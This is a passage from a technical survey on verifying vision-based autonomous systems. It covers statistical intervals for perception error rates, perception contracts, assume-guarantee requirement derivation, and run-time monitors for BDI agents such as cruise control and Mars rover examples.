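To calculate the failure probabilities for the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test pictures represent the pictures the network will receive in use, and that this distribution stays fixed. If the test pictures are unrepresentative, the error rates in the confusion matrix are wrong from the start. If the distribution changes, rates that were right become wrong. PRISM can't detect either problem, because it computes an exact answer from whatever error rates it is given.

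Even when both assumptions hold, a finite test set gives only an estimate of each rate, and the estimate is poor for any class that appears in few pictures.

### Twenty pictures of people

Suppose the search robot's testers photograph 2,000 squares in collapsed buildings. Only 20 of the pictures show a person, and the detector misses two of those, a miss rate of 10%. With the earlier false alarm rate of 5%, the robot leaves the person behind in 0.95⁸ × 0.10 = 6.6% of searches (rounded to 7% in the earlier table).

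However, a detector with a miss rate of 28% would also miss two or fewer of 20 people about one time in twenty. The Clopper–Pearson method's 95% upper limit on the true miss rate is the highest rate that would still give a result this good 5% of the time, which here is about 28%. In the table, the measured miss rate stays at 10%, the false alarm rate is treated as known, and only the number of pictures changes.

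| Pictures of people | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Upper limit on the chance of leaving the person behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 28.3% | 18.7% |
| 200 | 20 | 14.2% | 9.4% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 11.2% | 7.4% |

Even if the detector found all 20 people, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 13.9%, because the sample is so small. The other 1,980 pictures don't help estimate the miss rate because nobody is in them.

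Three statements about this robot are easy to confuse:

- **"The robot leaves the person behind in at most 6.6% of searches."** The percentage is a share of searches. The statement is true if the miss rate really is 10% or less.
- **"We are 95% confident that it does so in at most 18.7% of searches."** The 95% describes the testing procedure. If many teams each tested the same detector on 20 fresh pictures of people, at least 95% of them would calculate a limit that is correct. Any one limit is either right or wrong.
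- **"This holds if the conditions of use match the test data."** This has no percentage, and more pictures from the same source don't make it any more likely to be true.

The camera in the earlier fog example misses 5% of people in clear air and 55% in fog. If testers work only in clear air and the detector misses 100 of 2,000 people, they can be 95% confident that the robot leaves the person behind in at most 3.9% of searches. In fog, with the same false alarm rate, the robot would leave the person behind in 36%. The confidence statement is correct for clear air, so rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal that it fails in fog.

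### Intervals for the taxiing aircraft

A system with many error rates needs an interval for the final probability, not just for each rate. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed such intervals with a tool called FACT, which works in four steps:

1. The analyst replaces each measured probability in the Markov chain with a symbol and supplies the counts behind it.
2. The tool derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of those symbols. For the aircraft's first three moves, the main term is the probability of three wrong commands in a row, and each command's probability is itself a formula in the matrix entries.
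3. The tool computes an interval for every symbol, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together with the chosen confidence.
4. It searches those intervals for the values that make the formula lowest and highest.

If the test pictures are representative, the resulting interval contains the true failure probability of the modelled system with at least the chosen confidence.

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and the intervals are narrower for the aircraft with the run-time guard. Without the guard, the estimated chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves is 0.9%, and a standard large-sample approximation with their counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.0%. FACT's own interval should be somewhat wider, since the method is deliberately conservative. Most of the uncertainty comes from the row of the matrix estimated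 from 1,972 pictures of an aircraft pointing right, because the route off the taxiway uses that row twice. A tester who wants a narrower interval should therefore collect more pictures of that heading.

The interval doesn't account for mistakes in the model. In the version that Păsăreanu and colleagues print for FACT, two counts for the unguarded aircraft are swapped. In pictures taken on the line, the network classified the aircraft as left of the line 40 times and right of it 604 times, but the printed model has 604 for left and 40 for right. With the swapped counts, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves is 1.4%, well above the interval of 0.8% to 1.0%.

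Computation limits the method more than data does. FACT could analyze only the first three moves within two hours, so the 21% chance of leaving the taxiway within 29 moves has no confidence interval.

To get this result, Păsăreanu and colleagues left out of their model every error that never occurred in the test set. For example, the network never classified any of the 398 pictures of an aircraft in the far-left band as right of the line. If the aircraft were also pointing left, that error could make the controller steer it straight ahead and off the taxiway. With no occurrences in 398 trials, the 95% upper limit on the error's probability is 0.75%, but its probability in the model is zero. In the one case where they ran FACT both ways, keeping the unseen errors changed the interval very little and raised the running time from 6 seconds to 141.

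### Error rates that vary within a state

FACT's intervals still treat each row of the matrix as one fixed set of rates, but TaxiNet may be more accurate at one edge of a position band than at the other. A row gives the average over the test pictures, so it can overstate TaxiNet's accuracy for an aircraft that stays near the worse edge.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow for this variation. Their example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, with a detector that works better at short range. They build the perception model in three steps:

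1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. To be 95% confident in all the intervals together, divide the 5% among the bins. With 20 bins, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%.
3. Fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data, giving the detection rate at each distance. Find how much the curve changes across each bin, and widen that bin's interval by this amount at both ends.

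One test uses an artificial detector with a known detection rate of 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. For a bin that covers this whole stretch, the average rate is 50% and the curve changes by 24 percentage points, so even with unlimited data the final interval would run from about 26% to 74%. With bins one metre wide, the interval would need widening by only about 2 points on each side, but each bin would contain a tenth as many pictures, so the designer has to balance the two effects.

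The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of one value. PRISM computes the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision over all values in those ranges. The main theorem is that the real system's probability lies between these two, with the confidence chosen in step 2. The theorem assumes that the model of the car's motion and controller includes everything the car could do, and that the true detection rate varies within each bin by no more than the fitted curve does.

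The weak point is the assumption about the curve, which Cleaveland and colleagues report largely held in their tests. They leave a theoretical study for later. A logistic curve over distance can only rise or fall steadily. If the detector failed in one short stretch, for example where a street lamp reflects off the obstacle, the curve would smooth the failure away and the interval could be too narrow.

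A realistic test used the driving simulator CARLA and the object detector YOLO11, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. First, 500 slow approaches produced 181,000 labelled detection results for the model. The braking system then ran 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true chance of avoiding a collision was between 30% and 38% with 95% confidence.

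The full method's range contained this interval at every bin width tested. Without the widening in step 3, it did so only for small bins. The range from a model that used the measured rates without intervals never contained the true probability. With the artificial detector, the full method's ranges were also always correct but became very wide for large bins.

The Clopper–Pearson method assumes independent trials, but the 181,000 results come from only 500 approaches, about 360 from each. A wide bin contains several successive pictures from the same approach, so its interval is probably too narrow. All the approaches were also to the same car in a simulator, so the figures don't apply to a pedestrian or a wet road.

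### A separate model for each lighting condition

If testers know which conditions matter, they can measure the error rates under each one separately. Watson and colleagues sorted the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark sets and found that the network classified 91.25% of headings correctly in the bright set and 53.87% in the dark set. When the aircraft in a dark picture was on the line and pointing straight, the network classified it as on the line but pointing left 621 times and correctly 499 times.

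They built a perception model for each set and combined each model with the same controller and aircraft. A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. The table gives the highest probability of an error over two scenarios, for two kinds of start. Each start must hold with probability at least 0.9, and the analysis assumes the worst case for the remaining probability.

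| Lighting | Starts on the line, pointing straight | Starts in the far-right band |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The last row uses one perception model built from all the pictures, as in the original TaxiNet study. This amounts to picking the lighting at random at every step, which doesn't happen at a real airport. The resulting figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. An operator who relied on it could reject a system that is adequate in daylight, or approve it for use at night.

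To combine scenarios efficiently, Watson and colleagues summarise each one with a table of the probabilities of moving between safe states and a list of the error probabilities from each state. Computing these summaries took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet. After that, finding the error probability for any sequence of bright and dark periods takes only a few matrix multiplications.

They also give a rule for when nobody knows the sequence of scenarios in advance. The analyst looks for a condition on the system's starting probabilities. If it holds at the start of any scenario, the chance of an error in that scenario must be at most ε, and if no error occurs, the condition must hold again at the end. The chance of an error over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

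The two-state chain introduced earlier, which fails with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2, shows how this works. Take the condition that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst start is 0.7 on state 1 and 0.3 on state 2, which gives ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. If the chain doesn't fail, its new probabilities satisfy the same condition. The bound for two steps is 1 − 0.83² = 31%, and the exact worst case is 30%. (Watson and colleagues use the same chain and condition with ε = 0.15, which is too low for this start.)

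For TaxiNet, the smallest ε reported for mixed lighting is 0.306, which bounds the risk at 52% after two periods and 84% after five. These bounds apply only to starts that satisfy the condition, so the table can show a higher risk for two dark periods. For bright periods alone, ε can be 0.01, which limits the risk to 9.6% over ten periods. The rule is therefore most useful as an argument for restricting where and when a system operates.

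The method covers only the conditions that someone has listed and photographed. If those are bright and dark, dusk fits neither, and Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes to future work. They also treat the measured error rates as exact. Dividing the test set by condition leaves fewer pictures for estimating each rate, so intervals would be wider than for the pooled model. A designer could combine this approach with Cleaveland and colleagues' intervals, but would need to collect enough pictures of each class in each condition.

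### Testing the model in a new environment

When a system moves to a new place, its operators need to know whether the old perception model still fits. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a method that gives a separate probability for each part of the claim:

- 1 − β is the lowest probability that a run meets its requirement, over every system the interval model allows.
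- 1 − α is the confidence that the original system is one of those the model allows.
- 1 − γ is the probability that the system in the new environment is also one of them.

The last of these lets testers measure whether the conditions of use match the test data. They collect new pictures whose true states are known. For each state, they first treat every combination of error rates as equally likely, then update these probabilities with the new data. The state's score is the updated probability that its error rates lie within the old model's intervals.

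Suppose the search robot's old model allows miss rates up to 14.2%, the upper limit estimated from 200 pictures of people. At a new site, testers take 50 pictures of people. If the detector misses 4, the probability that its miss rate there is within the limit is 87%. If it misses 12, the probability is 2%, and the old guarantee should not be used at that site.

Choosing a smaller α widens the model's intervals, so a new environment is more likely to fit, but the guaranteed success rate falls. An interval model that allowed every miss rate from 0% to 100% would fit any site but guarantee almost nothing.

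Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that travels to a waypoint and has only a noisy estimate of where the waypoint is. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. PRISM computed a guaranteed success rate of at least 69% from the starting corner, and the agent succeeded in every test run without a shift. They also checked the model against four new data sets from the same environment and ten from environments shifted by adding a constant error to the estimates.

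| Environment | Size of the added error | Actual success rate | Probability that the model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (4 data sets) | 0 | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Shifted (10 data sets) | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0% |

The separation is perfect, but Peper and colleagues excluded shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model. A tester at a new site would need the check most for shifts of that size, since a drop in the success rate to 50% is easy to notice without statistics.

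The scores are also medians over all the tiles. Peper and colleagues point out that the lowest score would be the conservative choice, but tiles with little new data would dominate it. With a median of 70%, up to half of the tiles may fit less well, and a robot could spend most of its time in them. The theorem that extends the guarantee to the new environment requires confidence that the whole model fits, which the median doesn't provide.

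The 95% confidence in the original model has a similar gap. The printed algorithm divides the 5% error level among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the 576 tiles, so that confidence applies only to each tile separately. The algorithm also creates no interval for estimates that never occurred in a tile's 200 samples, so it again treats unseen errors as impossible.

In a second test, on the Mountain Car task described earlier, the verified success probability was 99.91% from two example states. In both, the car was already close to the top and moving fast, so there were only a few steps in which perception errors could occur.

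The check needs the true state behind every new picture, so someone has to collect and label data at the new site before the system relies on the old guarantee there. If fog arrives a week later, the guarantee may fail again, and the operators would have to collect and label new data to find out.

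## Working out how accurate perception must be

The last two sections calculated how often a system fails from its network's errors. An engineer can also work backwards from a controller and a safety limit to find which perception errors the system can tolerate. A team can then train and test the network against that requirement.

### Harmless and fatal confusions

The obvious requirement is a minimum accuracy, such as 95% of pictures labelled correctly. Suppose the search robot's classifier has the labels "person", "debris" and "floor", and testers have 50 pictures of people, 450 of debris and 500 of floor. They compare two networks:

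| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Labels 100 pictures of debris "floor" | Labels 30 pictures of people "debris" |
| Accuracy | 90% | 97% |
| People missed | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Only network B meets the requirement, but it would make the robot abandon 60% of the people it looks at. Network A's errors don't affect what the robot does, because the robot forms the same belief, `no_human`, from "debris" and "floor". Engineers therefore have to derive the requirement from what the agent does with each label.

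Whether an error matters can also depend on when it happens. The theorem about the search robot assumed that the sensors are always correct, which is more than the robot needs. If it stops at the first sighting, errors that the detector would have made in later squares don't matter.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning proves a property of a system one part at a time. If M₁ and M₂ are the two parts, P is the property and A is an assumption, the basic rule is:

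1. M₁ guarantees P in any system that satisfies A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

For the taxiing aircraft, M₁ is the controller and the aircraft's motion, M₂ is the camera and the network, and P is the property that the aircraft stays within its two limits. Many assumptions would make line 1 true. One is that the network is always right, but this also rules out harmless errors. The weakest assumption is the one that M₂ satisfies if and only if M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

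Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, generate this assumption automatically for the TaxiNet system. They use three bands for position (left, on the line, right) and three for heading. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace the camera and network with a component that always reports the true state, and check the system. The model checker found no errors, so any remaining failure must come from perception.
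2. Remove that component and let the estimate take any value at every step. This worst case covers every possible network and every kind of weather.
3. Find the sequences of true states and estimates that end in failure, and trace each failure back to the estimate that made it unavoidable. The sequences that remain are the weakest assumption.
4. For each true state, list the estimates that do not lead to failure. This list is a local requirement, which testers can check on a single labelled picture.

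Suppose the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would exceed the heading limit, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for three estimates: "right of the line, pointing right", "right of the line, straight" and "on the line, pointing right". The local requirement allows these three and forbids the other six. If the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, no single command can break a limit, so the requirement allows all nine estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that meets every local requirement satisfies the weakest assumption.

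They also report TaxiNet's measured error rates for these bands. The table below combines those rates with the local requirements. A fatal estimate is one that makes the aircraft break a limit on its next move.

| True position and heading | Estimates allowed | Chance that the estimate is exactly right | Chance that it is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line, straight | 9 of 9 | 65% | 0% |
| On the line, pointing left | 6 of 9 | 92% | 0.2% |
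| On the line, pointing right | 6 of 9 | 50% | 10% |
| Left, straight | 6 of 9 | 22% | 1.4% |
| Left, pointing left | 3 of 9 | 31% | 2.9% |
| Right, straight | 6 of 9 | 41% | 12% |
| Right, pointing right | 3 of 9 | 31% | 26% |

(The aircraft in this model can't reach the other two combinations.) TaxiNet is equally accurate in the fifth and seventh rows, but its estimates are about nine times as likely to be fatal in the seventh. A team training the network to meet the requirement would start with the last row, whereas one training for accuracy would start with the fourth, where the network is wrong 78% of the time but almost always harmlessly. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner is using the local requirements to help set requirements for the network.

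The system doesn't know its true state in operation, so they also generate an assumption that mentions only the sequence of estimates. (The next section covers its use as an alarm.) It is small compared with the model of the controller and aircraft:

| Position bands | States in the model | States in the assumption | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
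| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The assumption has one state for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. The estimates determine the controller's commands, and the aircraft in the model always follows those commands exactly, so the assumption can track the true position without a camera.

A real aircraft does not always move as commanded. Suppose a gust could turn an aircraft that was told to go straight. After one such command, it might be left of the line and pointing left, where it must turn right, or right of the line and pointing right, where it must turn left. No estimate is safe in both cases, so no sequence of estimates whose first command is "go straight" could guarantee safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption about estimates alone can turn out to be empty, which means that nothing the network reports would guarantee safety.

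### Perception contracts

With continuous estimates, the question becomes how far off an estimate may be. A perception contract answers it with a bound that depends on the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that gives a set of estimates M(x) for each true state x and meets two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
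- **Correctness:** if the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the system stays in a chosen set of safe states.

The set of safe states is an invariant, meaning the system never leaves it when perception is perfect. A verifier can prove correctness because it concerns the controller and the motion model, whereas conformance concerns the camera and the network.

An early version of the idea came in 2022 from Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They studied a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. The controller receives estimates of the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. Hsieh and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells and built the bound for each cell in three steps:

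1. Fit a linear formula that predicts the network's average estimate from the true values, using labelled pictures. This captures any consistent bias, such as placing the car too far left.
2. Use an optimiser to find the estimate closest to that average that would make the controller break the invariant.
3. Allow every estimate that is closer to the average than this one.

The data therefore determine the centre of the bound, and the safety requirement determines its size. The proof replaces the camera and network with a function that can return any value within the bound. CBMC, a model checker for C programs, then confirmed that the controller's code and the motion model preserve the invariant.

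They also measured how often the real network stayed within the bound, using at least 300 pictures per cell. With the finest division, into 160 cells, several cells scored over 90%. The score was close to zero around the lane centre, although a centred car is in little danger. The invariant required that the car's deviation never increase, and almost any error increases the deviation of a centred car. With a looser invariant, which only kept the deviation below a fixed limit, the low scores at the centre disappeared. They remained for a car near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, which is a real danger. A low score can thus come from an unnecessarily strict invariant as well as from a poor network.

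With 300 pictures, a tester can be 90% confident that the true score is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. Hsieh and colleagues warn that this confidence is not the probability that the car is safe, because the test pictures may not match what the car meets. Yet they also conclude that the whole system is safe in the cells that score over 90%. That doesn't follow, because conformance has to hold for every picture, and this controller acts ten times a second. If one picture in ten falls outside the bound, independently of the others, the car has a 35% chance of getting through one second without a violation. A violation may do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after it.

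A single circle around an average can also exclude many safe estimates. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses logical formulas instead and finds them with two programs, a learner and a solver. The learner starts with pairs of true and estimated values from labelled pictures, all of which preserve the invariant, and proposes a decision tree that accepts them. The solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds the pair as a counterexample and proposes a new tree.

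The resulting contract accepts all the safe training pairs. It also preserves the invariant, though Astorga and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the proof. When the solver's numerical approximations produce only false counterexamples, they accept the contract without a strict proof. They report that the contracts also classified estimates well in later test runs.

### Requirements stated as rates

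A contract forbids certain errors outright, but any real network will sometimes make them, so designers can instead ask which error rates are acceptable. Suppose the search robot must find the person in at least 90% of searches, the person is equally likely to be in any of the nine squares, and the detector's errors are independent.

| False alarm rate per square | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
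| 0% | 90% |
| 1% | 93.7% |
| 2% | 97.5% |
| 3% | impossible |

The requirement is therefore a set of acceptable combinations of miss rate and false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate is above about 2.7%, even a detector that never misses a person does not meet it.

The search robot is simple enough for a formula, but designers of most systems have only a simulator. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) estimates the acceptable combinations by simulating the complete closed loop, without needing to know how the simulator works inside. Because simulation takes time, the method chooses its trials selectively. It combines Gaussian processes, which predict the result for an untried combination from nearby ones, with threshold bandits, which choose trials to find the combinations that meet a threshold. On a vision-based system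 for avoiding aircraft collisions, this was more accurate and efficient than either technique alone. The result is an estimate for the simulated system, not a proof.

Engineers can also take the consequences of errors into account when training perception. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a function that measures how much each perception error affects the closed loop, and uses it to penalise errors in training and to generate training data. In a system that detects and avoids other aircraft, this increased safety by 37% over a baseline. The method gives no guarantee, and it doesn't yet cover systems that filter their estimates over time. A BDI agent would raise a similar difficulty because its beliefs persist, so the harm from a wrong percept depends on what the agent already believes.

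### Showing that a network meets its requirement

The main objection to this work is that it may be impossible to show that a neural network meets a derived requirement, even an exact one. Line 2 of the assume-guarantee rule is the premise that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal check of this infeasible. This is partly because of the network's size, but also because TaxiNet's local requirements cover every picture that the camera could take from a given position, in any light and on any surface. Astorga and colleagues point out that no formal specification exists of which images correspond to which true state. Even a perfect tool for analysing networks would need one. The guarantee for the whole system therefore remains conditional, as it was when the sensors were assumed to be correct.

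One reply is that testers can still refute the requirement. The table for TaxiNet is enough to refute a requirement that allows no fatal estimates, since the network makes them 26% of the time in one state. Where testers find no violation, they can put an upper limit on the rate of violations and use it in a probabilistic model. Astorga and colleagues add that checking estimates against a contract reveals more than watching for accidents. An estimate that meets the contract is safe at every speed and on every road surface that the model covers, even those missing from the test drive.

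Engineers can also restrict the conditions of use until the network meets its contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its algorithm identifies the states and surroundings in which each manoeuvre is safe, and can find conditions, such as a low sun, that may make the manoeuvre unsafe. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends contracts to show that a system settles towards its target, as well as that it stays within safe states. It uses these contracts to find the range of conditions in which a vision-based system remains stable. Operators must still recognise when conditions leave that range.

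Another option is to keep the network and make the controller more cautious. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes a learned function that estimates how wrong the network's output might be, so that the controller can allow for the error. Miao and colleagues apply a similar idea to a simulated car that follows other vehicles in varied weather. A second learned model turns each estimate into a set of states the car might be in, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. This correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system became unsafe, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to the second model, whose sets did not always contain the true state. The correction therefore has its own conformance condition, which also depends on a neural network.

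## Checking belief assumptions while the agent runs

Nobody can prove in advance that a camera and its network will meet a perception assumption in every condition, but a program called a run-time monitor can watch for violations during operation. It checks only the current run, so it needs far less computation than a model checker, but it can report a violation only when one occurs. The assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues generated for the taxiing aircraft suits monitoring because it mentions only the network's estimates. A monitor can step through the assumption's states as estimates arrive and reject the first estimate that would make a failure unavoidable, before the controller acts on it.

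For a BDI agent, many of the assumptions are in the environment model that the verifier wrote for the model checker, so engineers can build a monitor from that model.

### One description for the model checker and the monitor

Ferrando and colleagues call an environment model unstructured if it allows every combination of percepts at any time, and structured if it excludes some, for example by assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once. They write these assumptions once, in a small language, and software uses that description to generate both the model for AJPF and the monitor that detects runs that break the assumptions.

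The designer lists the agent's beliefs and actions, then adds three kinds of constraints. A "when" constraint allows one belief only while another holds. A "before" constraint delays a belief until some other belief or action has occurred. A "cause" constraint requires an action to produce a belief. For example, a rover that raises its camera mast must next believe that the mast is open.

A compiler turns this description into a trace expression, a formula that defines the allowed sequences of events. The events are the agent's actions and the abstraction engine's additions and removals of beliefs. For model checking, a translator writes a Java class with one branch for each permitted set of percepts. While the agent runs, a monitor checks each event in turn against the same trace expression and reports a violation if the expression doesn't allow the event at that point in the sequence.

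In the cruise control example, one constraint is that the car believes the driver is accelerating only when it also believes that accelerating is safe. The monitor for it has three states:

| Beliefs that currently hold | Event that raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| Neither | Adding `driver_accelerates` |
| `safe` only | None |
| `safe` and `driver_accelerates` | Removing `safe` |

The last row makes this assumption hard to satisfy. If the car ahead brakes suddenly while the driver is accelerating, the engine removes `safe` and the monitor reports a violation, no matter how quickly the driver reacts.

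The model and the monitor also differ slightly. AJPF changes all the percepts at once, so the model allows both beliefs to disappear in one step. The monitor receives the two removals separately, and raises an alarm if the removal of `safe` comes first. Ferrando and colleagues leave proving that the generated Java model matches the trace expression to future work.

### The cruise control agent

The property that Ferrando and colleagues checked was

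□ (**B** safe → □ ◇ (**B** safe ∨ **B** braking))

In words, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, from any later moment it will eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. AJPF explored 7,378 states in 12 minutes and 7 seconds with unstructured percepts. Adding two assumptions reduced this to 2,947 states in 4 minutes and 33 seconds, about 40% of the states and 38% of the time.

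The first assumption is the one in the table. The second is that the car doesn't believe it has reached the speed limit until it has believed that the driver accelerated. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit, but the agent's main plan is to accelerate by itself while the driver presses neither pedal. If the driver hasn't touched the accelerator since the monitor started, the agent would set off an alarm by reaching its goal. The model that AJPF checked contains no such run. The language can express a better constraint, that the agent's own `accelerate` action must come before the belief.

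The saving doesn't depend on this assumption. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier version of the example, which assumes instead that the driver never presses both pedals at once. That assumption reduces the number of states from 949 to 355.

The original agent lets the driver accelerate only when it believes this is safe, and it brakes in unsafe conditions even if the driver is pressing the accelerator. Because many people think an autonomous vehicle should not override its driver, Ferrando and colleagues wrote a second version without these restrictions. The property is false for this version in the unstructured model, since a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from ever braking. It is true in the structured model, because the driver in that model never accelerates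 in unsafe conditions.

They then connected the second version to a motorway simulator and caused a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. When the unsafe acceleration occurred, the monitor logged an error that it could not accept the addition of `driver_accelerates` in its current state. The error showed that the proof no longer covered the run, but it came at the same time as the dangerous action and did not stop it.

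The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds on average to process an event, and this time did not grow over a sequence of 500 events. The system used almost the same amount of memory with the monitor as without it.

Structured models matter more for larger agents. For a simulated Mars rover that patrols four points, AJPF ran out of memory with unstructured percepts, but finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states once the designers added nine constraints. To test the monitor, Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail to open. The alarm came only when the agent issued its next wheel command, because the monitor can detect a missing belief only when another event arrives in its place. Similarly, no monitor can refute an assumption that something will eventually happen, since it may still happen later.

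### False beliefs that break no rule

The monitor receives the agent's beliefs, which can be false. Suppose the cruise control's distance sensor overestimates the gap, so the abstraction engine keeps the belief `safe` although the car ahead is close. When the driver accelerates, the monitor moves to the state in which the agent believes both `safe` and that the driver is accelerating, and the cars collide without an alarm. With a correct sensor, the same acceleration would have raised an alarm. A sensor error can also cause a false alarm by making the engine remove `safe` on an empty road while the driver is accelerating. Ferrando and colleagues leave noise and uncertainty in beliefs to future work.

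A monitor of this kind can expose a false belief only if the belief conflicts with another belief or action that the description mentions. Designers can add constraints that bad perception is likely to break, such as a rule that a tracked object cannot return to a label it has lost. In the Tempe crash, the flickering label would have broken this rule no later than 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car still had just enough room to stop.

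Another weakness of ordinary monitors is that they treat a missing statement as false, as the `~B` test in a Gwendolen guard does. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) uses the example of a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. Its monitor sometimes can't distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or gamma radiation from alpha or beta.

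In the example run, the rover finds a cut in the first barrel, meets gamma radiation at the first two barrels, and correctly returns to base for decontamination. An ordinary monitor that never receives the statements about cuts and radiation wrongly reports that the rover broke a rule by abandoning its mission when there was no gamma radiation, and that the rover inspected a barrel without a cut and moved on to the next.

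Ferrando and Malvone change the monitor by replacing each statement with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If neither is present, the statement's truth is unknown. The designer then groups the statements that the monitor can't tell apart. The monitor records a group as true only if all its members are true, and as false only if all are false. If it can't tell cuts from rust stains, for example, a barrel with a cut but no rust stain adds nothing to the record.

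An ordinary monitor has three possible verdicts: the property is satisfied, it is violated, or the run so far doesn't settle the matter. The new monitor adds three more:

- The property's value will stay undefined, whatever happens next.
- The monitor will never be able to report a violation, but may still report that the property is satisfied.
- The monitor will never be able to report that the property is satisfied, but may still report a violation.

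Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever the new monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with perfect information would report the same. The new monitor therefore can't reach either of the two wrong conclusions in the example run. They also define a rational monitor, which can manage what it can distinguish as it runs.

The proof assumes that everything the monitor records is true. It covers a classifier that can't decide between a cut and rust, but not one that confidently reports rust when there is a cut. A designer could reduce this gap with prediction sets. If the set for a picture contained both labels, the abstraction layer would send neither statement. The monitor's verdicts would then be correct in every run where all the sets contain the true label.

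### Monitors that look at perception

A monitor needs evidence from outside the agent's beliefs to catch a confident mistake. One source is the sensor input. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each picture differs from the training pictures and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. It may compute the score from the picture, from the values inside the network (which TaxiNet's guard also uses), or with a second network trained for the purpose.

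Engineers can set the false alarm rate of such a detector directly. If 1% of familiar pictures score above the threshold, then at ten pictures a second the detector raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, assuming independent scores. Engineers can't set the missed alarm rate directly, because it depends on kinds of picture that nobody has collected.

A classifier can also label unfamiliar pictures correctly and familiar ones wrongly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, point out that it isn't clear how far an unfamiliar picture of a stop sign undermines a proof that a car won't collide. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of pictures, and its detector for unfamiliar pictures rejects 60% of those and 10% of the correctly labelled ones. The detector then rejects 12.5% of all pictures, and 2.3% of the rest are still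 mislabelled. A verifier could lower the error rate in a probabilistic model from 5% to 2.3%, but not to zero.

A second source of evidence is another sensor. If a camera reports a clear square and a laser scanner reports an obstacle, at least one is wrong, and the monitor can raise an alarm without identifying which. This check fails when both sensors are wrong in the same way. In the earlier fog example, the camera and the scanner both miss the person in 36% of foggy cases, so their reports agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

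A third source is the system's motion. If a vehicle turns left and its sensors report a right turn, either the sensors or the model of its motion is wrong. A monitor that checks for such conflicts needs a model that limits which readings can follow each other, but it doesn't need labelled pictures.

### Combining several monitors

A proof usually needs several assumptions, and each monitor covers one of them. Ruchkin and colleagues combine the monitors into a single estimate of whether the proof applies. They first verify the system and write the proof's assumptions as a logical formula, such as A₁ ∧ A₂. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and they calibrate it on recorded runs. They combine the confidences with a function chosen to suit the formula.

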